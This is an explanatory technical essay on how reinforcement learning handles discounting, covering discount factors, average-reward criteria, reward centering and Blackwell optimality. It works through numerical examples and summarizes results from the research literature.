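The choice of discount factor also depends on the structure of the environment. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) derive a bound that accounts for how much actions affect later states. If actions have no effect on later states, as when today's film recommendation doesn't influence tomorrow's, γ = 0 loses nothing. Lefebvre and Durand also argue that short horizons may help when the agent sees only part of the state.

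### A lower γ as a penalty

Many systems learn values directly from experience without building a model of the environment. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) showed in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that, for these systems, lowering γ is equivalent to penalizing large value estimates.

They start from the learning signal in Sutton's temporal-difference method, which for a reward r and a move from state s to s′ is the error

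r + γV(s′) − V(s).

We can rewrite this error using γ_eval:

(γ/γ_eval) × [ (γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval−γ)/γ)V(s) ].

The fraction in front of the brackets makes the learning steps smaller, and the first term inside them is a scaled-up reward. The next two terms are the same as in ordinary learning with discount factor γ_eval. The last term pulls V(s) towards zero, exactly as a penalty of λV(s)² would, with λ = (γ_eval−γ)/(2γ).

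Training at γ = 0.9 when γ_eval is 0.99 is therefore the same as training at 0.99 with rewards 1.1 times as large, step sizes 0.91 times as large, and a penalty with λ = 0.05. For a single state that gives a reward of 1 at every time step, training at 0.9 gives a value of 10. The penalized version also gives V = 10, because its error is zero when 1.1 + 0.99V − V − 0.1V = 0.

The algorithm applies the penalty each time a state appears in the data, so states that rarely appear get little correction, although their estimates tend to be the least reliable. Amit and colleagues therefore predicted that a lower γ would help more when the data covered all states evenly.

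They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated grids of 16 squares and averaged the results. A lower γ made value estimates more accurate when data was scarce, and it helped more when the data covered the grid evenly, as predicted. It also helped more when the process moved slowly between parts of the grid, which made a short sample less representative. L2 regularization, a standard penalty on the squared parameters of the value function, worked about as well.

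Amit and colleagues then trained robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo for at most 200,000 steps and judged them by their undiscounted reward. With all 200,000 steps, the best γ was around 0.99, the customary choice. With fewer steps, lower values were generally better. The results varied widely between robots, and L2 regularization sometimes worked better than a lower γ and sometimes worse. Amit and colleagues recommend testing several values of γ for each environment and amount of data.

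### How long is a step?

An agent that acts 10 times per second with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, or 10 seconds. If it acts 50 times per second with the same γ, its horizon shrinks to 2 seconds.

An agent that acts twice as often needs the square root of its original γ to keep the same discounting per second, because two steps now cover the time that one did before. More generally, *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) uses γ^δt for a step of length δt, where γ is the discount factor for one unit of time. It also multiplies each reward by δt, so that acting more often doesn't increase the total reward. In the example, going from 10 to 50 actions per second requires raising the per-step discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998.

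Short time steps can cause problems even with the right γ. An action that lasts a fiftieth of a second barely affects the long-run total reward, so different actions have nearly equal values, and small errors in a learned Q-function can put them in the wrong order. Tallec and colleagues proved that the differences in value shrink to zero as the step does. They propose learning these differences separately and scaling them up by 1/δt, where δt is the length of the step.

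*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment in which OpenAI took a skilled version of OpenAI Five with a γ of 0.9993, or an effective horizon of about three minutes, and continued training it with different horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate against the original, up to the longest tested (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains got smaller. This fits the finding that a learner benefits from a higher γ as it gathers experience. Khetarpal and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent that faces a series of similar tasks and raise γ as it learns what the tasks have in common.

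*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a still higher γ of 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, for an effective horizon of 14 minutes. Yet OpenAI trained the network's memory by backpropagating errors through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. A learner can pursue distant rewards without backpropagating errors over the whole interval because its value predictions estimate the rewards likely to come later.

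### Why language models train with γ = 1

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. When developers train it to solve maths or coding problems, each token is an action and each answer is usually one episode, or complete run of the task. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as an MDP with a deadline. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-answer token or reaches a length limit. A program called a verifier then gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total reward is the probability of a correct answer.

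*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) reports that language-model training commonly uses γ = 1, so that long answers are not penalized relative to short ones. In *Fibration Policy Optimization*, Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026) say that training language models, including agents that use tools, effectively requires γ = 1, because the correctness of an answer often isn't settled until it is complete. The same argument applies to a long agent task if the reward depends on the finished result.

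Even a mild discount per token becomes severe over a long answer. At γ = 0.99, a reward after 1,000 tokens has 0.004% of its full weight. A 500-token answer with a 1% chance of being right would score higher than a 1,000-token answer that is certain to be right. Some researchers still use a γ just below 1 to encourage shorter reasoning.

Setting γ to 1 removes some theoretical guarantees, even when every episode is finite. An older algorithm, trust-region policy optimization, guarantees improvement if each update keeps the new policy within a distance of (1−γ)/(8γ) of the old one. That distance is 0.0013 at γ = 0.99 and zero at γ = 1, so Li and colleagues conclude that the guarantee then covers no change to the policy. Popular methods for training language models still limit the size of updates, but developers choose the limit by experiment. Li and colleagues also consider raising γ gradually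 towards 1 during training, but reject this as impractical because discounted estimates are unstable when the reward is all or nothing.

Developers can still reduce noise with a second setting, λ (unrelated to the penalty above), which controls how much the algorithm relies on value predictions instead of the rewards that followed. At λ = 0, it uses the next reward and a prediction of the rest, while at λ = 1 it uses the full outcome, which is noisier but avoids prediction errors. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on training image generators, sets both γ and λ to 1 because its episodes are short and the reward comes at the end.

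### The end of the episode as a horizon

With a γ of 1, the score is the undiscounted total for one episode, so the horizon is still finite and nothing after the episode counts. A correct answer scores 1 whether it takes 200 tokens or 20,000, but an answer unfinished at the length limit will probably score zero. Developers who want faster answers have to add a penalty for length.

Where an episode ends can matter as much as the choice of γ. Suppose a chatbot can ask a clarifying question that makes its first reply 0.2 points worse and each of the next nine replies 0.1 points better. If each reply is a separate episode, asking the question lowers that episode's return by 0.2. If the whole conversation is one episode with γ = 1, asking raises the return by 0.7. Developers may also leave out later rewards on purpose, as in MONA, a training method intended to make AI systems safer.

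We can think of the end of an episode as a discount factor γ that drops from 1 to 0 at the last step. *AdaGamma* (2026) describes a more flexible algorithm, in which a neural network learns a separate γ for each state. A state with a low γ cuts off most of the reward that comes after it, so it acts as a partial ending within the episode. The network needs a training objective other than minimizing the errors in the value predictions, because that objective can lead to the same γ in every state.

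## What does maximizing average reward get right and what does it miss?

Some tasks have no episodes, and the system may run for years without a reset. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's stock and controlling the temperature of a data centre. If no real quantity, such as an interest rate or a risk of failure, determines γ in such a task, it seems natural to judge a policy by its average reward per step. A reward in the fifth year then counts as much as one today.

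### Gain and bias

A policy's gain, g, is its long-run average reward per step. Its bias, h(s), is the total by which the rewards from starting state s exceed or fall short of that average. (If this running total keeps oscillating, the bias is the average of the oscillation.)

Option A, which pays 10 now and nothing afterwards, has a gain of 0 and a bias of 10. Option B, which pays 1 per step from step 5 onward, has a gain of 1 and a bias of −5, because it misses five payments at the start. Maximizing average reward means choosing B, even if its payments started after a billion steps.

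Gain and bias also give an approximation to the discounted value, which Dewanto and Gallagher trace to Blackwell's 1962 paper:

discounted value ≈ g/(1−γ) + h(s).

For option B at γ = 0.99, this gives 100 − 5 = 95, and the exact value is 95.1. At γ = 0.9 it gives 5, and the exact value is 5.9. The error vanishes as γ approaches 1.

### Howard's method

Suppose a policy runs for a large number of steps, n, starting from state s. Its expected total reward is about ng + h(s). We can also count the first step separately. It earns r(s) and leads to some next state s′, from which the remaining steps earn about (n−1)g + h(s′). The two totals must be equal, so

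h(s) + g = r(s) + Σ p(s′|s)h(s′).

In words, bias plus gain equals the reward now plus the expected bias of the next state. Howard used this equation to carry out policy iteration without a discount factor:

1. Solve the equations for the current policy's gain and biases. There is one more unknown than there are equations, so set the bias of one state to zero. Only the differences between states matter for the next step.
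2. In each state, switch to the action with the highest reward plus expected next bias. If the current action ties for the highest, keep it.
3. Repeat until no action changes.

Suppose the bus manager starts by never replacing the engine. The engine ends up at high mileage, where it earns 0.2 per period, so the gain is 0.2. If we set h(high) = 0, then h(low) + 0.2 = 1 + ½h(low), which gives h(low) = 1.6. At high mileage, keeping the engine scores 0.2 and replacing it scores −0.5 + 1.6 = 1.1, so the manager switches to replacing it. The new policy has a gain of 0.5, and the bias is 1 higher at low mileage than at high. Replacing the worn engine still scores higher than keeping it, so the method stops.

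The contraction proof requires γ to be below 1, so it doesn't apply here, but Howard's method doesn't depend on that proof. If every policy eventually settles into a single group of states, each round of switches either raises the gain, or leaves the gain unchanged and raises the bias of some state without lowering that of any other. The improvements must therefore stop, as they do with discounting.

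### Regions that a policy never leaves

Some policies can lead to separate regions that they never leave. Suppose one region gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 2. The gain then depends on the starting state, so Howard's method needs a gain g(s) for each state and a second equation, g(s) = Σ p(s′|s)g(s′). The method compares actions by the expected gain of the next state and uses rewards and biases only to break ties. It therefore ranks an action that gives no immediate reward and leads to the second region above one that gives a reward of a million and leads to the first.

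Irreversible moves are a bigger problem for a learner, which may enter a bad region before finding out that it is bad. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, give the example of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that cannot get up after a fall. Without resets, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy in this task.

Theorists often avoid the problem by assuming that the environment is communicating, which means that for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other. The best achievable gain is then the same from every state. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) notes that average-reward algorithms that learn without a model typically need this assumption to converge, whereas discounting provides a contraction in any environment.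 The assumption is strong outside the laboratory, where some changes are irreversible. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) gives the example of losing an arm.

### Costs that the average ignores

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes into the same endless loop, which gives a reward of 1 per step. One route is harmless, and the other causes damage that carries a one-time penalty of 100. The damage lowers the robot's average reward by 0.1 after 1,000 steps and by 0.0001 after a million. In the limit it has no effect, so both routes have a gain of 1. The harmless route's bias is higher by 100, and the overtaking criterion also ranks that route higher.

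If the robot will run for only 1,000 steps, the damage reduces its total reward by a tenth, but the average-reward criterion cannot reflect this loss.

Howard's method avoids the damage in this example because its improvement step scores the penalty-free route 100 higher, but it can miss other pointless penalties. Suppose two rooms each give a reward of 1 per step forever, and a policy leaves room 2 for room 1 for a one-time reward of −100. With h(1) = 0, the evaluation equation gives h(2) = −101. Staying in room 2 for a step scores 1 − 101 = −100, and leaving scores −100 + 0 = −100. The two actions tie because the score for staying is calculated as if the robot leaves one step later and takes the penalty then. The method therefore keeps the policy of leaving, even though leaving brings a penalty and no benefit.

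Mahadevan (1996), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar limitation in learning algorithms. Several could provably maximize the gain, but none could reliably pick the policy with the highest bias among those with the highest gain. Breaking such ties requires a more sensitive criterion, such as Blackwell optimality.

### Why γ can drop out

There is a way of combining discounted values that always ranks policies by their gain. Suppose a policy settles into a single group of states, and let d(s) be the share of time it spends in state s in the long run. If we draw the starting state at random with these probabilities, every later state has the same probabilities. The expected reward is then g at every step, so the expected discounted total is g + γg + γ²g + …, or g/(1−γ). This total is also the average of the discounted values V(s), weighted by d(s). Therefore

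Σ d(s)V(s) = g/(1−γ).

Changing γ multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so the policies' ranking stays the same. In the bus example, replacing worn engines scores 5 at γ = 0.9 and never replacing them scores 2. At γ = 0.99, the scores are 50 and 20. Naik and colleagues note that any other fixed discount weights with a finite sum also give the same ranking.

It might seem to follow that any algorithm that maximizes discounted value also maximizes average reward. The bus example at γ = 0.5 shows why it doesn't:

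| Policy | Discounted value at low mileage | Discounted value at high mileage | Long-run share of time at low mileage | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace worn engines | 1.40 | 0.20 | 2/3 | 1.0 |
| Never replace | 1.47 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.4 |

Never replacing the engine has the higher discounted value in both states, but it has the lower weighted average because the engine spends all its time in the worse state. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the Long-Term Average Reward for Continuing MDPs*, explain that this happens because the weights d(s) depend on the policy. Q-learning selects the best action in each state without accounting for how that action changes the weights. At γ = 0.5 it would learn never to replace the engine, so the choice of γ still matters for Q-learning.

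### Is discounted learning an optimization problem?

An optimization problem consists of a set of options and an objective that gives each option a number. Naik and colleagues argue that the usual formulation of discounted learning in continuing tasks has no such objective. Under that formulation, a policy is optimal if its discounted value in every state is at least as high as any other policy's. A system that can store a separate action for each state can always represent such a policy.

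Large systems instead use function approximation. They represent the policy with a neural network or another formula that has far fewer parameters than there are states. This formula cannot express every policy, and among those it can express, there may be none that is best in every state.

For example, suppose a robot alternates between morning and evening shifts, but its network cannot tell them apart and has to choose the same action in both. Action a earns 1 in the morning and nothing in the evening. Action b earns nothing in the morning and 1.05 in the evening. At γ = 0.9, the scores are:

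| Action | Discounted value from morning | Discounted value from evening | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.5 |
| b | 4.97 | 5.53 | 0.525 |

Action a is better from the morning and b is better from the evening, so neither action, nor any random mixture of the two, is optimal by the usual definition. Action b ranks first by gain, which is a single number for each action.

But discounting can also provide a single number if the designer fixes a distribution of starting states and maximizes the expected discounted total from there. If the robot always starts in the morning, a is best, but if it is equally likely to start in either shift, b is best, by 5.25 to 5. Both problems are well defined even if the network can't tell the shifts apart.

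Naik and colleagues reject this reply. They object that it gives too much importance to the early part of the system's run, since a long-running system may never return to its starting states. Weighting some other set of states, they say, amounts to posing a different problem with different starting states. These are reasons to think that the objective is a bad one for continuing tasks, but they don't show that it isn't an objective. The paper's title is therefore true of the usual state-by-state definition but too strong as a claim about discounting in general.

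Their objection is persuasive when γ is artificial. At γ = 0.99, the first 1,000 steps carry more than 99.99% of the weight. If a controller acts once a second, its first 17 minutes determine almost the whole score, even if it will run for years. The objection is much weaker if money earns interest or the system could fail at any moment, because early rewards really are worth more in those cases.

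Comparing policies by average reward can also require choosing the starting states. If a policy can end up in separate regions, its gain depends on where it starts, and one policy may have a higher gain than another from some states and a lower gain from others.

### When the two scores agree in the limit

Hutter compared average and discounted reward for arbitrary streams of bounded rewards, without assuming an MDP. He asked whether two scores converge to the same number. The first is the average reward from step 1 to step m, as m grows. The second is the discounted sum of all rewards from step k onward, divided by the total weight on those rewards, as k grows. Dividing by the total weight gives a constant reward of 1 a score of 1.

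When rewards are bounded and the discount weights never increase and have a finite sum, the average and discounted scores have the same limit if both limits exist. Whether the existence of one limit guarantees the other depends on how the horizon changes as the agent ages. Hutter measures the horizon at step k as the total remaining weight divided by the current step's weight, which gives the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) for exponential discounting.

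| Weight on step k | Horizon at step k | If the average has a limit, must the discounted score have one? | If the discounted score has a limit, must the average have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| γᵏ | 1/(1−γ) | No | Yes |
| 1/(k(k+1)) | k + 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1/(k ln²k) | about k ln k | Yes | No |

If the average reward converges to a limit, the discounted score also converges, provided the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age. When the horizon grows in proportion to age or more slowly, convergence of the discounted score implies convergence of the average. Exponential discounting has a constant horizon, so only the second result applies to it.

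Under exponential discounting, the score of a reward stream can fail to converge even when its average reward does. For the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the average approaches ½, but at γ = 0.9 the discounted score alternates between 0.53 and 0.47, depending on whether the next reward is a 1 or a 0. The gap can be much larger. If the stream contains one 1, then two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, and so on, the average still approaches ½. But once the runs are much longer than the effective horizon, the discounted score is close to 1 at the start of a run of 1s and close to 0 at the start of a run of 0s. If the reward at step k instead has weight 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon grows along with the runs and the score approaches ½.

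With a faster-growing horizon, the discounted score can converge even when the average doesn't. For example, if each run is twice as long as the one before, the average keeps oscillating between ⅓ and ⅔, but the discounted score converges to ½ under the weights in the last row of the table.

Hutter's theorem compares the average and discounted scores of the same reward stream, so it doesn't imply that maximizing one also maximizes the other. For example, a manager who never replaces the bus engine eventually earns 0.2 every period. Both scores then equal 0.2, even though replacing worn engines would earn 0.5 on average.

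### R-learning

Schwartz (1993), in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, asked whether researchers discounted "out of desire or necessity" and answered that it was neither. His alternative, R-learning, is a version of Q-learning with no γ. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action taken towards

reward − (estimated gain) + (the largest estimate in the next state).

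This has the same form as Howard's equation, with the gain moved to the other side. The algorithm also has to learn the gain. It updates this estimate only after taking the action it currently rates highest, because exploratory actions would distort it. In Schwartz's first experiments, R-learning did much better than Q-learning on some simple problems.

Mahadevan tested R-learning more thoroughly in a grid world with random movements and on a simulated robot. With careful tuning, R-learning could beat Q-learning on both tasks, but it was quite sensitive to how the agent explored and could get stuck repeating a poor cycle of actions.

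Later researchers combined these ideas with neural networks. Xu and colleagues studied a network of 8 sensors serving 24 users that had to keep data fresh without wasting the sensors' energy. They compared R-learning with a method that keeps its estimates from drifting by subtracting the value of a fixed reference state. The second method's results varied greatly with the choice of reference state, and there were far too many states to try them all. R-learning was much more stable. Xu and colleagues also had it learn the gain from every action instead of only the highest-rated ones, because neural networks need a lot of exploration and the original rule would discard much of that data.

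### Reward centering

A learner can also keep the discount factor γ and still use an estimate of the average reward, g. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) subtracts this estimate from each reward before applying an ordinary discounted algorithm. This removes the term g/(1−γ), which is the same in every state and so doesn't affect which action is best.

Their simplest example has three states in a cycle, with a reward of 3 for leaving the first state and 0 for leaving the others, so the gain is 1. The discounted value of the first state is 11.07 at γ = 0.9 and 101.01 at γ = 0.99. After centering, the values are 1.07 and 1.01, close to the bias of 1. Without centering, a learner has to estimate the same large constant separately for every state, and small errors in those estimates can hide the differences that should determine which action to take.

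In a test where Q-learning decided which jobs to admit to a set of busy servers, the learned values at γ = 0.999 were around 1,434 without centering and 0.51 with it. Ordinary Q-learning performed worse as γ approached 1, while the centered version did not. Centering also made the learner robust to a constant shift in the rewards. Adding c to every reward raises all discounted values by c/(1−γ) but leaves the centered values unchanged.

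A running average of rewards can give the wrong gain if the learner collects data with one policy while evaluating another. In one experiment, the evaluated policy had a gain of 0.25, but the running average settled near 0.5 because the policy collecting the data visited states with higher rewards more often. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.25 in the gain shifts the values by 25. Naik and colleagues reduced this problem by updating the gain estimate with the same error signal that updates the values.

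Centering does not suit episodic tasks. If a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, the best policy gets there quickly. Subtracting the average reward of −1 makes every reward zero, so all policies look equally good.

Wan and colleagues tested centering on a larger scale, with four standard algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks. They first measured the problem that centering is supposed to solve. Without centering, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the average reward in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, though some drops were tiny. On one version of a humanoid running task, the algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their advantage over random actions.

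They then compared each algorithm with and without centering. The next table shows how much centering increased the advantage over random actions. The last column leaves out Swimmer, in which a snake-like robot has to move forward, because its results were extreme.

| Algorithm | Mean improvement, 15 tasks | Mean improvement without Swimmer |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% |
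| SAC | 158% | 7% |
| PPO | 9% | 7% |

Most of SAC's apparent improvement came from Swimmer, where centering increased its advantage by 2,273%. With centering, performance still fell at high values of γ, though much less sharply than without it, so Wan and colleagues recommend continuing to tune γ on complex tasks.

Wan and colleagues also found that counting rewards after a reset changes what the robots learn. In one set of tasks, a robot that fell lost 10 points and went back to a starting position. They trained some policies to count only the rewards before the next reset and others to count the rewards after it too. On the humanoid task, SAC's policies that counted rewards after resets earned 8.0 per step, compared with 6.2 for those that didn't, but they fell about 164 times in 10,000 steps instead of once or twice. The extra reward from running fast outweighed the penalties for falling.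 Designers who care about the falls themselves have to set a higher penalty. Raising it from 1 to 100 cut the number of falls to about 2, and the robots earned almost as much per step, not counting the penalties.

Kazemi and colleagues use average reward for goals where ignoring the beginning does no harm. These goals are rules about endless behaviour that no finite beginning can break, such as a rule that a robot must keep returning to its charging station. To check such a rule, the system has to track the robot's progress with a small state machine. Combining this machine with the environment can create regions that the learner cannot leave, even if the environment itself is communicating. Kazemi and colleagues construct the rewards to prevent this. In tests without resets, their method reliably found optimal policies where earlier methods failed. When resets were available, it trained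 about as quickly as those methods. It can also maximize a separate average reward among the policies most likely to satisfy the rule.

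## What is Blackwell optimality, and can it be computed or learned?

The long-run average ignores one-off losses, and a discounted total depends on a γ that may not describe anything real. In 1962 David Blackwell studied a criterion that avoids both problems. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted value from every state for every γ sufficiently close to 1. In the abstract reproduced by Celebratio Mathematica, Blackwell says he treats γ = 1 as a limiting case of smaller values, which he considers simpler than Howard's method.

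### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell proved that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a stationary policy that is Blackwell optimal. This isn't obvious, because the best policy might keep changing as γ approaches 1. The proof shows that it eventually stops changing:

1. For a fixed stationary policy, the Bellman equation becomes one linear equation per state. Solving these equations takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so the policy's value from each state is one polynomial in γ divided by another.
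2. The difference between two policies' values is also a ratio of polynomials. Unless the two values are always equal, they can be equal at only finitely many values of γ, because a polynomial has finitely many roots. The policies can swap places only there.
3. There are finitely many stationary policies and states, so there are finitely many of these swap points in total. Above the highest one, no ranking changes.
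4. At any γ above that point, some stationary policy is best from every state. It remains best at every higher γ, so it is Blackwell optimal.

In the bus example, replacing worn engines has a value of (5γ−2)/(2(1−γ)(2+γ)) from high mileage, and never replacing them has a value of 0.2/(1−γ). The two values are equal only at γ = 14/23, or about 0.609. Replacing worn engines is better at every higher γ, so it is Blackwell optimal.

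Option A pays 10 now, and option B pays 1 per step from step 5. This choice also has one swap point, because B's value γ⁵/(1−γ) rises with γ and reaches 10 at about γ = 0.930. B is better for every γ above that.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) define the Blackwell discount factor as the lowest value above which the best discounted policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. It is about 0.930 for the choice between A and B, and 0.609 for the bus. If this value is known, solving an ordinary discounted problem with a higher γ gives a Blackwell-optimal policy.

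A planner can miss the Blackwell-optimal policy even at a γ where that policy is best, because another policy may tie with it. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action pays 1 immediately. A second pays 0, then 6, then −8, and a third pays 0, then 8/3, then −16/9. The first action is Blackwell optimal, and it is among the best at every γ from 1/2 upwards. But at γ = 3/4 the third action is also worth exactly 1, so a planner using that γ might choose it. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that earlier papers, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, often overlooked the difference between a γ at which the Blackwell-optimal policy is best and one at which no other policy ties with it.

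The first action is also best when γ is below 1/4, while the second is best between 1/4 and 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the better of two policies can change any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. Getting the same policy at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999 therefore doesn't show that the policy is Blackwell optimal.

No single γ is high enough for every problem. In the example from Kaelbling and colleagues, the third action yields 11 per step and the second yields 10, but the third is better only when γ is above 10/11. If the third yielded only 10.001, γ would have to be above 0.9999. Likewise, in theorems about γ close to 1, including some on power-seeking, how close γ must be depends on the environment.

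Grand-Clément and Petrik derived a γ that is always high enough for a given problem. The swap points of two policies are roots of a polynomial, and 1 is always a root of the same polynomial. A theorem about polynomials with whole-number coefficients gives a minimum distance between different roots, so no swap can happen within that distance of 1. If every reward and probability is a fraction with denominator m, the distance is greater than

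η = 1/(2N^(N/2+2) × (L+1)^N), with N = 2|S|−1 and L = 2|S| × r × m^(2|S|) × 4^|S|.

Here |S| is the number of states and r is the largest numerator among the rewards, ignoring signs. For the bus, |S| = 2, m = 10 and r = 10, so N = 3, L is 6.4 million and η is about 4 × 10⁻²³. The formula therefore requires a γ of about 1 − 4 × 10⁻²³, although any γ above 0.609 is enough.

Standard 64-bit arithmetic would round that γ to 1. Even with more precise arithmetic, value iteration would need about 10²³ sweeps to cut the error a hundredfold, which would take over three million years at a billion sweeps per second. With 10 states and the same kinds of fractions, η falls to about 10⁻⁵⁵³.

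The bound is so extreme because it has to cover the worst polynomial of a given size. Grand-Clément and Petrik expect that tighter bounds are possible for the polynomials that arise in MDPs. Their result still matters in theory because the number of digits in η grows only roughly as the square of the number of states. Some linear-programming methods have running times that depend on the number of digits, so they can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time, without assumptions about which states the policies can reach.

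### Gain first, then bias, then timing

The approximation g/(1−γ) + h(s) for a policy's discounted value, based on its gain g and bias h(s), leaves an error with a structure of its own. *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (2016) calls the full formula the Blackwell series expansion. If ρ = (1−γ)/γ is the interest rate that corresponds to γ, the value is

v = (1+ρ) × (g/ρ + h + y₁ρ + y₂ρ² + …).

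The term y₁ depends on when the rewards that make up the bias arrive. For option B, it is 15, the negative of the sum of the biases at each step from the start (−5, −4, −3, −2, −1 and then zero). The table compares option B with two one-off payments.

| Stream | Gain | Bias | y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 at step 0, then nothing | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 10 at step 1, then nothing | 0 | 10 | −20 |
| 1 per step from step 5 (option B) | 1 | −5 | 15 |

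As ρ approaches zero, any difference in gain eventually outweighs any difference in bias, because the formula divides the gain by ρ. Policies with the same gain are ranked by bias, and those with the same bias as well are ranked by y₁. The operations researcher Arthur Veinott turned this ordering into a series of criteria called n-discount optimality. A policy that is best by gain is −1-discount optimal, one that is also best by bias is 0-discount optimal, and so on, and a Blackwell-optimal policy meets every criterion in the series.

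Blackwell optimality selects the harmless route for the delivery robot, because the two routes have the same gain and the harmless one has a higher bias. It also rules out the pointless move between two rooms that Howard's method failed to exclude, because staying is worth 101 more than leaving at every γ.

A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest possible gain, however. If option A paid ten million now, B would still be Blackwell optimal, although it would be better only when γ exceeded about 0.9999999. The criterion also implies slight impatience. It ranks 10 at step 0 above 10 at step 1 because the earlier payment is worth more at every γ below 1, even though the difference shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

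Before Grand-Clément and Petrik's work, there were two main ways to compute Blackwell-optimal policies. One solves the levels in order, from the gain up to level |S|−1, which always suffices. The other tracks how the best policy changes as γ rises. *Sensitivity-Analysis in Discounted Markovian Decision Problems* (Hordijk, Dekker and Kallenberg, 1985) does this with a linear-programming procedure that covers the whole range of γ. For Kaelbling and colleagues' three actions, the result would be that the first is best up to γ = 0.585, the second up to 0.909, and the third after that. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe both methods as difficult to implement and knew of no available implementation of either.

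### Axioms for patient preferences

Blackwell defined his criterion through discounting, but someone who rejects discounting can reach nearly the same criterion from axioms. Jonsson (2017), in *On Permutations and Equity Among Generations*, used strong Pareto, the condition from the earlier impossibility theorems that raising payoffs improves a stream, together with two others:

- Invariance: adding the same stream to two others doesn't change their ranking.
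- Compensation: if a stream has a long-run average, delaying it by one period and receiving that average in the gap is exactly as good as not delaying it.

To compare streams u and v with the same gain, let σ be the stream of running totals of u − v. Then u − v equals σ minus (0, σ), which is σ delayed by one period. By invariance, u is therefore at least as good as v exactly when σ is at least as good as (0, σ). By compensation, σ is as good as (a, σ), where a is the average of σ. By strong Pareto, (a, σ) is at least as good as (0, σ) exactly when a is at least zero. So the better stream has the higher average running total.

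Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, describes two reward streams that cannot be ranked by the overtaking criterion. The first is 2, 0, 2, 0, …, and the second is c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. When c is between 0 and 2, neither running total stays ahead, because the first minus the second alternates between 2−c and −c. That difference averages 1−c, so the first stream is better when c is below 1 and the second when c is above 1.

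At c = 1, the two streams are equally good under the axioms. The first is still better under Blackwell optimality, because its discounted value is higher by 2/(1+γ) − 1, which is positive for every γ below 1. The axioms therefore give the slightly weaker criterion of 0-discount optimality, which compares gain and then bias.

Jonsson also considered a longer list of axioms, including equal treatment of periods and Koopmans's stationarity. If a preference satisfies them and ranks some stationary policy best among stationary policies, that policy is also best by the average of running totals. This doesn't contradict Basu and Mitra's impossibility theorem, because the criterion only has to rank the streams that stationary policies can produce, and it compares two numbers in order instead of giving each stream a single score.

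### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, a Blackwell-optimal policy can fail to maximize the average reward. Flynn (1974), in *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, gave an example with bounded rewards and finitely many actions, along with conditions that prevent this.

The two criteria can disagree about a stream of alternating runs of 1s and 0s, each run twice as long as the last, whose running average never settles. Discounting smooths the oscillation, so for γ near 1 the stream's discounted value stays within about 1% of 0.5/(1−γ). The stream therefore beats a constant 0.4 per step at every γ close enough to 1. But its running average repeatedly falls below 0.4, so a cautious decision maker who judges a stream by the lowest level its average keeps returning to would choose the constant. No stationary policy in a finite MDP can produce this stream, because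 the process would need to keep track of longer and longer runs.

Some problems with infinitely many states still have Blackwell-optimal policies. The Brown University lecture notes *Blackwell Optimality* describe a server with two kinds of customers and no limit on queue length. Serving a less valuable customer earns money but may delay a more valuable one who arrives in the meantime. At high interest rates, never serving the less valuable customers can be best. If the server has enough capacity for everyone, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to serve them whenever none of the more valuable ones are waiting.

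### Aversion to risk

Blackwell's theorem concerns expected rewards, so it doesn't cover a decision maker who dislikes risk. A common way to account for risk is to replace the expected total with (1/κ) × ln E[e^(κS)], where S is the discounted total reward and a negative κ represents risk aversion. At κ = −0.1, a coin flip between 10 and nothing is worth 3.8 instead of 5.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (Pitera and Stettner, 2026) explains why Blackwell's proof fails here. Discounting shrinks later gambles, and people with these preferences are less averse to small gambles. If discounting halves the stakes of the coin flip, its value is 12% below the expected amount instead of 24%. The best action in a state can therefore depend on how much time has passed, so the best discounted policy may not be stationary. There are infinitely many non-stationary policies,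 so the argument from finitely many swap points no longer works.

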